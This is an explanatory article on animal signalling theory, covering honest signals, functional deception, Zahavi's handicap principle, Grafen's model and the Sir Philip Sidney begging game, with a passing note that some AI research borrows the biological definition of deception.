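# Honest signalling and frequency-dependent deception in animal communication

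## Signals, conflicting interests and what counts as deception

Signalling theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies why animals communicate and how far they can rely on one another's signals. It covers courtship songs and plumage, threats between rivals, the begging of nestlings, alarm calls, and the bright colours of poisonous prey. The animal that sends a signal is the signaller, and the one that responds is the receiver. Their interests often differ. A nestling benefits from more food than it is in its parents' interest to provide, and a weak stag benefits when a rival mistakes it for a strong one.

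That conflict makes it hard to see how communication survives. Laidre and Johnstone, in *Animal signals*, retell an argument that the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith modelled in the 1970s. Suppose a threat display reliably precedes attack, so rivals give way to it. A mutant that displays without being ready to fight will win food and territory at little risk. Its descendants spread until every animal displays, whatever it will do next, and rivals can no longer learn anything from the display. Receivers that ignore it then do better than those that flee, and once none flee, displaying gains nothing. By this reasoning, threats should have vanished. Yet Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, point out that signalling is nowhere more common than in aggressive conflicts.

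Whether reliable signals need a special explanation depends on the level at which selection acts. Many early students of animal behaviour assumed, often implicitly, that behaviour evolves to benefit the group or the species, in which case they need none. Most biologists now hold that selection acts mainly on individuals, so bluffing by signallers or scepticism by receivers can spread even when it harms their neighbours.

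### Signals, cues and deception

A signal is a trait or act that evolved because it changes the behaviour of receivers. A cue also informs others but did not evolve to do so. The rattle of a Pacific rattlesnake contains both. Rattling probably evolved because it wards off predators, which makes it a signal. But the click rate also rises with the snake's body temperature, and a warm snake is more agile and so more dangerous. *A primer on information and influence in animal communication* (Stegmann, 2013) describes playback experiments in which California ground squirrels flagged their tails more at the rattles of warm snakes than at those of cold snakes. The squirrels use the click rate as a cue to the snake's temperature, though rattling did not evolve to reveal it.

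An honest, or reliable, signal is one from which the receiver can infer the signaller's true state. Male frogs with deeper calls tend to be larger, so a female that benefits from a large mate can use pitch to find one. Searcy and Nowicki would test such a signal by measuring the correlation between pitch and size, and by checking that females do benefit from knowing size. The second is harder, because females might really be interested in something else, such as age. The correlation is also never perfect, and in frogs it is often rather low. Searcy and Nowicki therefore accept a signal as "honest on average" if receivers do better by attending to it than by ignoring it.

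Functional deception occurs when a signaller benefits from a receiver's mistaken response to a signal, whether or not the signaller intends it. Suppose a bird gives an alarm call when no predator is near, the rest of the flock dives for cover, and the caller takes the food they have left. This meets the conditions that Searcy and Nowicki set, because the flock's response helps the caller and would have been right if there were a predator, but there is none. The requirement of a benefit separates deception from error. A bird that mistakes a falling leaf for a hawk and gains nothing by calling has raised a false alarm without deceiving the flock.

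The definition leaves out intention partly because the intentions and beliefs of a bird or a shrimp are hard to measure. Searcy and Nowicki also exclude it on principle, because they study how natural selection shapes signals, and a false alarm should harm the flock and benefit the caller just as much whether or not the caller intends anything by it. Some AI researchers have borrowed this approach. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts Searcy and Nowicki's definition, and *AI Deception* (2025) also sets intentions aside.

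Defining deception by its effects fails to distinguish between very different kinds. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) draws on a scale that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. At the bottom is passive deception, such as mimicry or camouflage, which the animal cannot switch off. Next comes conditioned deception, and above that is tactical deception, which researchers have documented in primates and crows. These kinds differ in how quickly the deceiver can adjust when its trick fails.

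Searcy and Nowicki's definition also excludes silence. The biologist Marc Hauser would count silence as deception when an animal benefits from failing to give a signal that it normally gives in that situation, such as a food call. Searcy and Nowicki disagree. If an animal calls only when it finds more food than it can eat, its calls still reliably indicate large finds, and its silence about small ones does not break a convention.

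### The signalling game

Biologists analyse these conflicts with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues describe the elements that most models share. The signaller is in a state that the receiver cannot observe, and it chooses which signal to send, if any. The receiver observes the signal and chooses a response. Each side then gets a payoff, which in biology means a gain or loss in fitness, the representation of an individual's genes in later generations. The payoffs depend on the hidden state and the response, and the signal itself may reduce the signaller's payoff.

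In a nest, the hidden state is a chick's hunger, the signal is begging, and the response is food. Parents do best to feed the hungriest chick, but nearly every chick does better with more food. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no signaller or receiver can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a separating equilibrium, signallers in different states send different signals. Hungry chicks beg, fed chicks keep quiet, and parents feed the ones that beg. In a pooling equilibrium, all signallers behave alike, so signals carry no information. For example, every chick might stay silent while the parents ignore begging when they share out food. A chick that began to beg would then get no more food, and a parent that began to watch for begging would learn nothing.

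The separating equilibrium, in which only hungry chicks beg, is the fragile one. If begging does not reduce a chick's fitness and a fed chick still gains from food, the fed chick should beg too, and the equilibrium fails. It holds only if a fed chick has no net gain from begging.

Common interest can be enough to keep signals informative even when they are free. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) examined games with free signals and three equally likely states, three signals and three responses. They sampled 1,500 games with random payoffs at each level of common interest, measured by how similarly signaller and receiver ranked the responses in each state. The share of games with at least one equilibrium in which receivers used informative signals rose steadily with common interest. Every sampled game also had an equilibrium in which receivers used no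 information.

More surprisingly, a few games had an informative equilibrium even though the two sides ranked the responses in exactly opposite order in every state. In a simple example from Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, the receiver in one state settles for a response that pays each side 5, although another would pay the receiver 6. The signal's ambiguity protects the signaller, because the same signal is sometimes sent in a different state, where switching to the other response would pay the receiver nothing. The conflict here is also milder than the opposite rankings suggest, since both sides do nearly as well from the compromise as from their favourite outcome. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, makes a similar point about real fights, where each animal wants the other to concede but both would rather avoid a battle that might injure them.

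### Manipulation or information

In their 1978 paper "Animal signals: information or manipulation?", Richard Dawkins and John Krebs rejected what they called the classical ethological view, that signals evolve to be clear and informative because both parties benefit. They argued that natural selection favours behaviour that helps the actor, so a signal evolves because it makes the receiver do something that benefits the signaller. In a passage that Searcy and Nowicki quote, they wrote that if animals share information at all, "it is likely to be false information", and that biologists would probably do better to abandon the concept of information. The ethologist Robert Hinde replied in 1981 that they had misrepresented the ethologists' view. Ethologists had stressed displays in which an animal wavers between attack and retreat, and such an animal cannot inform a rival of its next move because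 it cannot predict that move itself.

Searcy and Nowicki think that Dawkins and Krebs refuted the cooperative view, but they see a serious gap in its replacement. Manipulation explains why signallers signal but not why receivers respond. If responding lowers a receiver's fitness on average, receivers that respond less will leave more descendants, and the response will fade. Dawkins and Krebs partly answered this objection by describing an arms race between manipulation and "sales resistance". In 1984 they brought information back into their account by adding that receivers evolve "mind-reading", by which they meant only using statistical regularities to predict what another animal will do.

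Manipulation may still explain how some signals begin. Male túngara frogs add a "chuck" to their whining mating call, and females prefer calls with chucks. Females of a related species share this preference even though their own males never chuck. This suggests that the preference is older than the sound, though later work has challenged that history. The males exploit an existing bias, but this need not harm the females. Such signals can also become informative. Laidre and Johnstone cite splitfin fish, in which signals that started as sensory traps later became reliable indicators of male quality. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) draw on both the information and manipulation views in *A general signalling theory*, arguing that signals provide information but that their function is to influence receivers rather than to inform them.

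The argument that receivers must gain on average is also limited, because it assumes that selection on receivers is strong enough to change them. An anglerfish attracts prey by dangling a lure that resembles their food. Chisausky and colleagues explain that the prey have not evolved to avoid the lure because anglerfish are rare compared with real food that looks similar. Fish therefore benefit on average from approaching things that look like the lure, even though approaching the lure itself always harms them.

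### How often a signal must be true

Let p be the probability that a signal is true, given that the receiver has observed it. A receiver that ignores a true signal loses D, and a receiver that responds to a false one loses F. Set the loss from a correct choice at zero. Responding then costs (1 − p)F on average, and ignoring the signal costs pD. The receiver should respond when

(1 − p)F < pD,

which rearranges to

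p > F/(F + D).

If a bird loses 1 unit by fleeing needlessly and 9 by ignoring a real predator, the threshold for fleeing is 1/(1 + 9), or 10% true alarms. When one alarm in ten is true, a bird that always flees loses 1 unit nine times and a bird that never flees loses 9 units once, so the two do equally well. If slightly more than one alarm in ten is true, always fleeing is better, even though nearly nine in ten are false. Searcy and Nowicki likewise conclude that deception can be more common than honesty when receivers gain enough by responding to honest signals and lose little by responding to false ones.

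The probability p depends on how common each type of signaller is, as well as on how often each type gives the signal. In Stegmann's red deer example, a stag must judge whether a roaring rival is strong. Suppose a strong stag has an 80% chance of roaring frequently and a weak one has a 5% chance. If half of all rivals are strong, a frequent roarer is strong with probability 0.94. If only one rival in twenty is strong, that probability is about 0.46. When F and D are equal, the threshold is one half, so the stag should retreat in the first population and stand its ground in the second.

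Számadó and colleagues argue that signals need not be honest to persist, "not even on average". If "honest on average" means that most signals are true, the threshold rule supports them. If it means, as Searcy and Nowicki intend, that receivers do better by attending than by ignoring, they need to show that receivers can go on responding at a net loss. One work they cite, Számadó (2017), *When honesty and cheating pay off*, simulated contests between weak and strong animals with two cost-free signals. Some populations evolved honest signalling, others a mixture of honest animals and cheats, and others no signalling at all. Because the receivers' responses also evolved, the result shows that cheating can last, but not that receivers can keep losing. The anglerfish is a better case for the objection, and its lure works only because the prey cannot easily tell it from a meal. The dispute is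 also partly about definitions. Laidre and Johnstone define a signal as something that benefits both parties on average, which rules out a net loss to receivers by definition.

Hurd raises a different doubt, about whether a receiver that follows the threshold rule is deceived at all. If 5% of the $20 bills in a city are counterfeit and everyone therefore treats a $20 bill as worth $19, people who accept the bills know the odds, and Hurd sees no need to call them deceived. The same goes for a flock that flees at every alarm when half the alarms are false, a proportion that studies have found in some birds. Each false alarm is still deceptive under the functional definition, because the birds flee from a predator that is not there. That definition applies to single signals, while Hurd's argument is about the receiver's policy, so a receiver can lose by a particular response and still be following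 the best policy available to it.

The rule also shows why deception tends to limit itself. With h true signals for every d false ones, p equals h/(h + d), and receivers should respond as long as d/h is less than D/F. In the alarm example, they will tolerate almost nine false calls for each true one. Beyond that they should stop responding, and the deceivers lose their reward. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy becomes less beneficial as it becomes more common. At the threshold, a receiver does equally well whether or not it responds, which allows hybrid equilibria in which some signallers deceive and receivers respond only part of the time.

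A moulting mantis shrimp (stomatopod) cannot back up a threat, but it threatens often, and rivals still flee. Laidre and Johnstone explain that the bluff works because few shrimps are moulting at any one time, while challenging a shrimp that can fight may be very dangerous. The moulting cycle limits the number of bluffers, but many signals have no such natural limit on cheats. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the cost of the signal itself restrains cheating in these cases.

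## The handicap principle and the models built on it

Zahavi set out to explain why females of many species prefer males with conspicuous ornaments, such as the peacock's train, when it was unclear that those males made better mates. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher had suggested that such a preference can sustain itself because, once most females prefer long trains, a female that chooses a long-trained male has attractive sons, even if the train indicates nothing else. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) rejected this explanation. He argued that females judge males by several traits at once, so a female that relied on an uninformative one would end up with a worse mate than her neighbours.

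Zahavi proposed that the peacock's train is useful to females because it endangers the male. Bright plumes attract predators and long ones make escape harder, so a male that survives with a large train has shown an ability that a plain male has not had to show. Zahavi called such a trait a handicap. It prevents bluffing because a low-quality male that grows a large train is unlikely to survive. The female is also at a disadvantage, since her mate is burdened and her sons may inherit the burden. An equally good male without a train would suit her better, but she cannot tell him apart from worse males.

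Zahavi applied the same reasoning to warblers that leave cover to sing. He argued that if song served only to reveal a male's location, it should have evolved to save energy and avoid predators, as many alarm calls have. He accepted that other hypotheses could explain each of these cases, and he did not present them as proof.

In later work, Amotz Zahavi put more weight on waste. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, quote a 1997 book in which he and Avishag Zahavi argue that an animal that wastes resources proves it has "enough assets to waste and more". By then he was applying the handicap principle to all signals, and he held that they evolve by a special "signal selection", which favours waste where ordinary natural selection favours efficiency. Penn and Számadó object that he never explained how this process works.

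### Early objections and a second version

Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that a choosy female's offspring inherit the handicap along with the good genes, and that the benefit need not outweigh the harm. Several mathematical models from that decade supported this objection. In one, the handicap failed to evolve even though only sons carried it and daughters inherited their father's quality without it. Dawkins also objected that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye.

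In 1977 Zahavi published a two-page letter proposing a different mechanism, in which males adjust their ornaments to their own condition. An ornament of a given size harms a male in poor condition more. In the 1975 version, predators and hardship remove the poor males that carry large ornaments, whereas in the 1977 version poor males grow smaller ornaments because a large one would do them more harm than good. Penn and Számadó regard this as a separate and sounder hypothesis, which other biologists wrongly merged with the first. The biologist Alan Grafen modelled the 1977 version mathematically.

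### Grafen's model

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, describes a game in which each male has a quality q that females cannot observe. The male "chooses" a signal strength a, which means only that natural selection can shape how strongly males of each quality signal. A female responds by giving him an assessment p, her estimate of his quality, and she does best when the estimate is correct. The male always does better with a higher p. In Grafen's worked example his fitness is

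p^r × q^a.

The first factor is his number of mates if he survives, and r measures how strongly that number depends on the females' assessment. The second factor is his chance of survival, which a stronger signal always lowers because q lies between 0 and 1.

One more unit of signal multiplies a male's survival by q, which is 0.7 for a strong male and 0.5 for a weak one. Suppose the extra unit also brings either male 1.6 times as many matings. The strong male's fitness is then multiplied by 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 and the weak male's by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the strong male gains and the weak male loses. The same is true if the extra unit multiplies matings by anything between about 1.43 and 2. Strong males then signal more than weak ones, which gives females a reason to keep rewarding the stronger signal.

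With a continuous range of qualities, each male should stop at the point where slightly more signal would add as much to r ln p as it takes from a ln q. If females also judge correctly, so that p = q, the solution is

A(q) = a₀ − r ln(ln q / ln q₀),

where A(q) is the signal of a male of quality q, q₀ is the quality of the worst male, and a₀ is the minimum signal, which the worst male gives. Take Grafen's values of q₀ = 0.2, a₀ = 1 and r = 3. The weak male should then signal at 3.53 and the strong male at 5.52. If the weak male copies the strong one, he gets 2.74 times as many matings but only a quarter of his former chance of survival, and his fitness falls by 31%. If the strong male drops to the weak male's level, his survival doubles but his matings fall by nearly two thirds, and he loses 26%. Neither gains by imitating the other, so the equilibrium is separating.

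A stronger signal reduces a strong male's chance of survival by a smaller proportion than a weak male's. When the signal rises from 3 to 4, the strong male's chance falls from 34% to 24%, and the weak male's from 12.5% to about 6%. The strong male loses more percentage points, but the proportional loss is what matters when survival and matings multiply. Grafen's general condition is therefore that the ratio of the fitness lost by signalling slightly more to the fitness gained from a slightly better assessment must be lower for better males.

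The model also shows why biologists cannot test the idea by checking whether males with large ornaments die sooner. At this equilibrium the worst male has a 20% chance of survival, the weak male 9% and the strong male 14%, so survival falls and then rises as signals get stronger. Penn and Számadó report that males with larger ornaments often survive better in nature, which is compatible with Grafen's model because those males may have been stronger to begin with.

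The overall level of signalling depends heavily on the worst males. Each male must signal enough to deter the one just below him, so a longer range of inferior males raises the signals of all those above them. As q₀ approaches zero in the example, the signals of the best males grow without limit.

Grafen also argued in the opposite direction, from stable signalling to cost. Females would not use an uninformative signal, and if the signal is informative, selection will adjust their assessments until they are correct. A male that signals more is then assessed as better. When signalling is stable, he gains nothing overall by signalling slightly more, so the extra signal must cost him something. Since better males signal more, it must cost them relatively less. Grafen concluded that any signal of quality that meets his assumptions must be a handicap, and that Zahavi had been right. Maynard Smith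 publicly apologised to Zahavi for his scepticism, and Dawkins withdrew his own.

The economist Michael Spence published a model very similar to Grafen's in 1973. In it, education shows employers that a worker is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, because able workers find it less costly to acquire. Penn and Számadó accept the logic of both models but deny that Grafen's supports Zahavi's claims about waste. They argue that a male that gives up some survival for a larger gain in matings has invested efficiently. This is true of the model, since each male in it chooses the signal that maximises his own fitness. Later theorists also disputed whether honest signallers must bear any cost at equilibrium.

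Grafen's vindication of the handicap principle did not resolve Maynard Smith's objection about inherited handicaps either. His companion paper on the genetics of mate choice assumes that the environment determines male quality, so females gain more young but not better genes. He also analysed a game in which females care about a male's survival after signalling, and found a similar equilibrium with weaker signals. Penn and Számadó cite a later model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which signalling was stable only if females did not bear the cost of the males' advertising.

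### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Maynard Smith wanted a version of the handicap argument that needed no calculus, and in 1991 he published the Sir Philip Sidney game. It is named after the Elizabethan poet who, lying wounded on a battlefield, is said to have given his water to another soldier because the other man needed it more. Biologists usually apply the game to a parent with one item of food and a chick that may beg for it.

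The chick is either needy or healthy, and only the chick knows which. A chick that gets the food has fitness 1. Without the food, a needy chick loses a and a healthy one loses a smaller amount, b. The parent has fitness 1 if it keeps the food and loses d if it gives the food away. Begging lowers the chick's fitness by c, whether or not the parent responds. Parent and chick share genes, so each one's inclusive fitness also counts the other's fitness, multiplied by their relatedness k, which is usually one half for a parent and its offspring.

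For begging to be honest, the parent must first want to feed only needy chicks. If it feeds a needy chick, it gets 1 − d for itself and k(1 − c) through the chick. If it refuses, it gets 1 for itself and k(1 − a − c) through the chick. The cost of begging cancels, because the chick has already paid it. Feeding is better when ka > d, or a > d/k. By the same comparison, refusing a healthy chick is better when b < d/k. Together these give

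b < d/k < a.

The chick must also want to beg only when needy. A needy chick gets 1 − c + k(1 − d) if it begs and is fed, and 1 − a + k if it stays silent. It should beg when a > c + kd. The quantity kd appears because the chick suffers, through shared genes, from its parent's loss. A healthy chick gets 1 − b + k by staying silent and should do so when b < c + kd. The second condition is therefore

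b < c + kd < a.

If a = 0.9, b = 0.25, d = 0.4 and k = 0.5, then d/k is 0.8, which lies between b and a, so the parent wants to feed only needy chicks. Since kd is 0.2, a healthy chick gains 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 from being fed, and a needy one gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Begging is honest if its cost is between 0.05 and 0.7, because only needy chicks then benefit from begging.

If b were only 0.15, the healthy chick would lose more through the harm to its parent than it gained from the food, and begging could be honest without a cost. In Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith says that this result "fell out" of the algebra. He had built the game to illustrate Zahavi's principle, but found a range of cases in which signals can be reliable without a cost.

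Where begging must be costly, the cost can cancel the benefit of communicating. In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare the honest equilibrium with one in which chicks never beg and the parent acts on the average chick. With the numbers above, a parent that cannot tell which chicks are needy should refuse them all unless about 85% or more are needy. Compared with no begging and universal refusal, needy chicks benefit from honest begging at any cost below 0.7, but the parent benefits only at a cost below 0.1. At a cost of 0.3, honest begging is stable even though the parent would do better if chicks never begged.

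Begging can leave both parent and chick worse off when nearly all chicks are needy. If 95% are needy, a parent that receives no signal should feed every chick. Honest begging lets the parent avoid feeding the few healthy ones, but nearly every chick has to beg. Even at 0.05, the lowest cost that keeps begging honest, both do worse than they would without signalling. The minimum cost does not fall as healthy chicks become rarer, because it depends only on what one healthy chick would gain by lying. In a continuous version of the game, with every level of need equally likely, Bergstrom and Lachmann found that both sides did worse with costly signalling whenever relatedness was below about 0.82, a range that includes parents and their young.

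Such an equilibrium persists because no animal benefits from changing its behaviour on its own. If a parent feeds only chicks that beg, a needy chick that keeps silent goes hungry. The difficulty of changing alone also makes it hard to explain how honest begging begins. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly honest signalling was stable, and simulated evolution from 1,000 random starting populations in each. In almost half of the games, only a very small share of starting populations evolved honest signalling. It evolved more often when the signal was less costly. When begging has too low a cost to be fully honest, it can still be partly informative.

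### Unequal benefits

In the Sir Philip Sidney game, begging costs needy and healthy chicks the same, but a needy chick gains more from food. H. Charles J. Godfray's model, also published in 1991, uses the same difference but lets hunger and begging vary continuously. A call of a given intensity costs every chick the same amount, but hungrier chicks gain more from the extra food and so call harder. At equilibrium, each level of need has its own level of begging, so parents can infer a chick's need from its begging.

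*One problem, too many solutions* describes a later result by Nöldeke and Samuelson: the cost of honest begging in this model is proportional to the parent's loss of fitness from giving up the food, and relatedness alone sets the proportion. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a little more food would add G to the chick's fitness and take L from the parent's. The parent should keep feeding until kG = L, so at that point G = L/k. The chick would still benefit from more, because it gains L/k and loses only kL through its parent. To keep it honest, begging for the extra food must cost the difference,

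(1/k − k)L.

With k = 0.5, that is one and a half times the parent's own loss. As k approaches 1, the conflict and the cost both disappear.

Grafen had applied his own model to begging with nearly the opposite prediction. He assumed that parents prefer to feed the chicks that are growing best, to avoid wasting food on sick ones, and that vigorous begging harms small chicks more. The strongest chicks should then beg hardest, whereas in Godfray's model the hungriest should. *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* links the two predictions to different conditions. Begging may reveal quality where some of the brood are likely to die, because parents then benefit from investing in the most valuable young.

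Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, tested how much spotless starling parents could learn from their chicks' begging. They filmed 24 wild broods, scoring 934 feeds, and recorded chicks in a laboratory 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. Chicks in wild broods stretched higher and begged earlier when they had waited longer for food, as Godfray's model predicts. But posture and calls together reduced uncertainty about the length of the wait by less than 5%. Whatever their hunger, chicks tended to jump quickly to the most intense posture and then relax, so begging reliably distinguished only extreme states. Some of the imprecision may arise because time since the last meal is an imperfect measure of need, but the chicks were still far from giving a separate signal for every level of hunger.

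### Measuring the cost

In both begging models, extra begging must be costly if a chick would otherwise gain by exaggerating. Early studies measured the oxygen that begging chicks consumed and concluded that begging used little energy. Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, point out that these measurements missed energy released without oxygen and are hard to convert into effects on fitness. Later researchers measured growth instead. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues cite six papers that found slower growth in chicks made to beg more and five that did not, with one paper in both groups.

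Results for immunity were more consistent. In studies of five bird species, chicks that begged more had weaker immune responses. But the researchers had stimulated those chicks for longer than the control chicks, and the extra handling could also have suppressed immunity by releasing stress hormones.

Parejo-Pulido and colleagues designed an experiment to remove that confound. They took 29 pairs of similar-sized starling chicks from 29 nests and carried both chicks to every feeding session, where they heard the same recorded parental call. They fed one chick as soon as it gaped and made the other beg for 30 seconds longer in each trial, or up to two extra minutes per session, in 12 sessions a day for two days. The two groups ate almost the same amount, 48.8 grams against 49.3. Extra begging had no significant effect on any of 14 measures, which included body mass, immune function, oxidative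 damage and stress hormones.

This is close to the comparison Godfray's model requires, since it isolates the cost of extra begging when hunger and food are the same. But the authors treat every confidence interval that includes zero as showing no effect, even though such an interval can also include a cost large enough to matter. In the worked example above, a loss of just over five percentage points of fitness is enough to keep healthy chicks quiet. Two days may also be too short. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* reports costs that did not appear in the short term.

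The experiment also excluded two costs that chicks may face in the wild. Intense begging can take food from present or future siblings, which harms the chick's genetic interests because siblings share many of its genes, and loud calls may attract predators. In Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game*, Zollman says that begging is easy for most bird species and does not attract predators, but Parejo-Pulido and colleagues count predation among the possible costs. Because a noisy chick endangers its whole brood, it is unclear how much this risk would restrain any one chick.

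There is also evidence against a large cost for the peacock's train, Zahavi's own leading example. Számadó and colleagues cite studies by Askew (2014) and Thavarajah and colleagues (2016) that failed to support the predictions of costly signalling. However, they warn against treating any physical cost of an ornament as a fitness cost. Finding little physical cost does not rule out a fitness cost either, since a train that barely affects movement could still make a male easier for predators to see.

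Számadó and colleagues also cite a 1982 experiment in which Malte Andersson altered the tail lengths of male widowbirds. They take it as evidence that long tails are beneficial investments and therefore contradict the handicap principle. Males with lengthened tails gained matings, which counts against the idea that ornaments are pure waste, but Grafen's model also predicts this gain. A direct test of that model would have to enlarge the ornaments of strong and weak males by the same amount and compare each group's proportional loss of survival with its gain in matings.

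## Whether honest signals must be costly

Studies of the oxygen that begging chicks consume, or of how a peacock moves with its train, measure the equilibrium cost, which is the cost of an honest signal when communication is stable. The cost of cheating is what a signaller would lose by sending a signal that does not match its state. In the Sir Philip Sidney game the two costs are equal, because begging lowers every chick's fitness by c. But only the cost of cheating keeps healthy chicks quiet. In the earlier example, a healthy chick gains 0.05 from food it does not need, so a begging cost of 0.1 deters it. If begging still cost a healthy chick 0.1 but cost a needy chick nothing, only needy chicks would beg, and parents could trust them.

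Hurd and Számadó showed in the 1990s that honest signals can be cost-free in games with only a few possible states and signals. Theorists still thought this was impossible when quality varies continuously, as in Grafen's model.

### A price that only cheats pay

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that it is possible. They began with a toy model in which an animal of quality q sends a signal s, which amounts to a claim about its quality. The cost of the signal is

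D(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and infinite if s > q.

In a hypothetical species, an animal can signal any quality up to its own at no cost, but dies if it exaggerates. Signallers benefit when receivers rate them highly, and receivers benefit from judging correctly. An animal that understated its quality would be rated lower and save nothing. Every animal therefore signals its true quality at no cost, and receivers can believe every signal.

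Real costs do not jump from zero to death, so Lachmann and colleagues also examined costs that rise smoothly. In that case, an animal does best by signalling honestly if benefit minus cost is greatest when it claims its true quality. At that point, claiming slightly more must add as much cost as benefit. This condition determines how steeply the cost rises at the true quality, but not its level there. The cost can therefore stay near zero for almost every claim below the true quality and start rising just before it.

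Suppose each extra unit of claimed quality brings one extra unit of fitness. Let x be the claim, and let it cost nothing until it comes within 0.1 of the true quality. From there, let the cost be

5(x − q + 0.1)².

If a signal's cost starts to rise 0.1 below the animal's true quality, and equals five times the square of the distance above that point, an honest animal's cost is 5 × 0.1² = 0.05. An animal that exaggerates by 0.1 gains 0.1, but its cost rises to 0.2, so it ends up 0.05 worse off than if it had been honest. An animal that understates its quality by 0.1 saves 0.05 but loses 0.1, so it is also 0.05 worse off. A sharper bend in the cost curve lowers the cost of honesty. If the cost starts to rise only 0.01 below the true quality, and curves upwards ten times as sharply, an honest animal's cost is 0.005.

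Lachmann and colleagues proved that such a cost function exists for smooth payoffs in general, and that the sharpness of the bend determines the minimum cost to honest signallers. They then applied the method to the two best-known models. In a version of Grafen's mating game, they found a cost function under which honest signalling lowers a male's survival by at most about 1%. In Godfray's begging game, they reduced the cost to less than 0.001 units of fitness. Honesty was costly in the original models because of how each defined cost. Grafen assumed that survival equals quality raised to the power of the signal, and Godfray assumed that a given call costs every chick the same.

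Part of Grafen's argument still holds, because at equilibrium a slightly stronger signal must cost slightly more. If costs change smoothly with signal strength, honest animals therefore signal a little beyond the least costly level. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of barn swallows, whose tail streamers are best for flight at an intermediate length. Males have streamers longer than this, as the theory predicts. But the excess can be small under the theory, and a male with slightly overlong streamers may still fly better than one with none.

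The proof shows that low-cost signals can be honest, but it doesn't show that such signals are common. They can be honest only if a signal's cost depends closely on the signaller's quality, which may not be true in real animals. If the main danger of begging is that predators hear it, hungry and fed chicks run the same risk, and Godfray's assumption is reasonable. Honest begging must then be costly wherever chicks would otherwise gain by exaggerating.

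The required difference in cost could arise if a signal is a by-product of the state it indicates. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (2024) simulates quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a chemical and respond when its concentration shows that enough others are present. Cooperating cells produce a baseline amount of the signal at no cost, while liars incur a cost to make it. Lying appeared only when signalling and responding both had low costs, and even then liars were a negligible share of the population. The simulation assumes this difference in cost, so it can show the effects of the difference but not whether real bacteria have it.

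Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, went further and derived a general formula for costs that keep signals honest. Let z be the amount of food or other resource that a signaller requests, and ẑ the amount that the receiver wants to give. In games where costs and benefits add up, their formula makes the signaller's fitness near the equilibrium approximately

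B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)².

Here B(ẑ) is the benefit of receiving ẑ, and ε is any positive number. Fitness is highest when the signaller requests exactly ẑ, whatever the value of D(q), their measure of equilibrium cost. An honest signal can therefore be costly, cost-free or even beneficial in itself. They trace the older conclusion that honest signals must be costly to the added assumptions that cost always rises with signal strength and that the worst signallers send no signal and incur no cost.

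The mathematics is sound, but D(q) does not depend on what the signaller requests. It raises or lowers an animal's payoff by the same amount whether or not the animal signals honestly, so it has no effect on honesty. Lachmann and colleagues measured cost differently, by comparing each signal with a fixed alternative such as not signalling. A signal can be beneficial by one measure and costly by the other, so the interpretation of the experiments also depends on which measure is used.

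### When cheap signals should be enough

If honest signals need not be costly, the peacock's large train needs an explanation. Lachmann and colleagues compare peacocks with male sparrows, whose dark throat patches indicate fighting ability and take few resources to grow. A sparrow can test a rival's claim by approaching or, at worst, starting a fight, and it can attack a bird that has exaggerated. A peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality this way because it shows only later, in the survival and fertility of her young, when she can no longer punish him. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict low production costs where the signaller and receiver have the same interests or the receiver can check the claim, and high production costs elsewhere.

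When receivers impose the cost of a signal, that cost depends on what they think the signaller claimed. If sparrows often misread one another's patches, honest birds will also get into costly fights. Honesty has a low cost when the cost of exaggerating rises sharply, and even occasional mistakes make that rise more gradual. Selection should therefore favour signals that are easy to read.

Lachmann and colleagues also expect signals kept honest by punishment to last longer. A peacock benefits from any mutation that makes a large train easier to grow, and a series of such mutations could make the train useless as a signal. A sparrow cannot reduce the punishment for cheating, because its rivals inflict it. This argument assumes that rivals benefit from attacking cheats, even though fighting can harm them too.

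The philosopher Ben Fraser offers two possible counterexamples in *Costly signalling theories* (2011), which separates intrinsic costs, such as the energy used to grow a peacock's train, from costs that other animals impose. In one, parents cannot easily check a chick's hunger, yet the main cost of begging may come from predators, which would make it an imposed cost. This objection is weak because verification matters only when the punishment has to fall on liars, and a predator that follows the noise endangers honest and dishonest chicks alike.

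Fraser's other example is stotting, in which a gazelle leaps high into the air after it notices a predator. Zahavi argued that only a fit gazelle has energy to waste on this. A predator could check the gazelle's fitness by chasing it, so Lachmann and colleagues would seem to predict a low-cost signal. Fraser accepts that biologists have not settled whether the energy cost keeps stotting honest. A chase is costly for the predator, but so is a fight between sparrows, which Lachmann and colleagues count as a way of checking. Their prediction needs a clearer standard for how easy checking must be.

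### Cheap words

Human language is hard for the handicap principle to explain, because people with conflicting interests talk to one another and a false sentence takes no more effort than a true one. Lachmann and colleagues argue that language could not work if honesty depended on the cost of producing words. They imagine a person asking a relative for food in a language whose six words ("goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three") can form nine requests.

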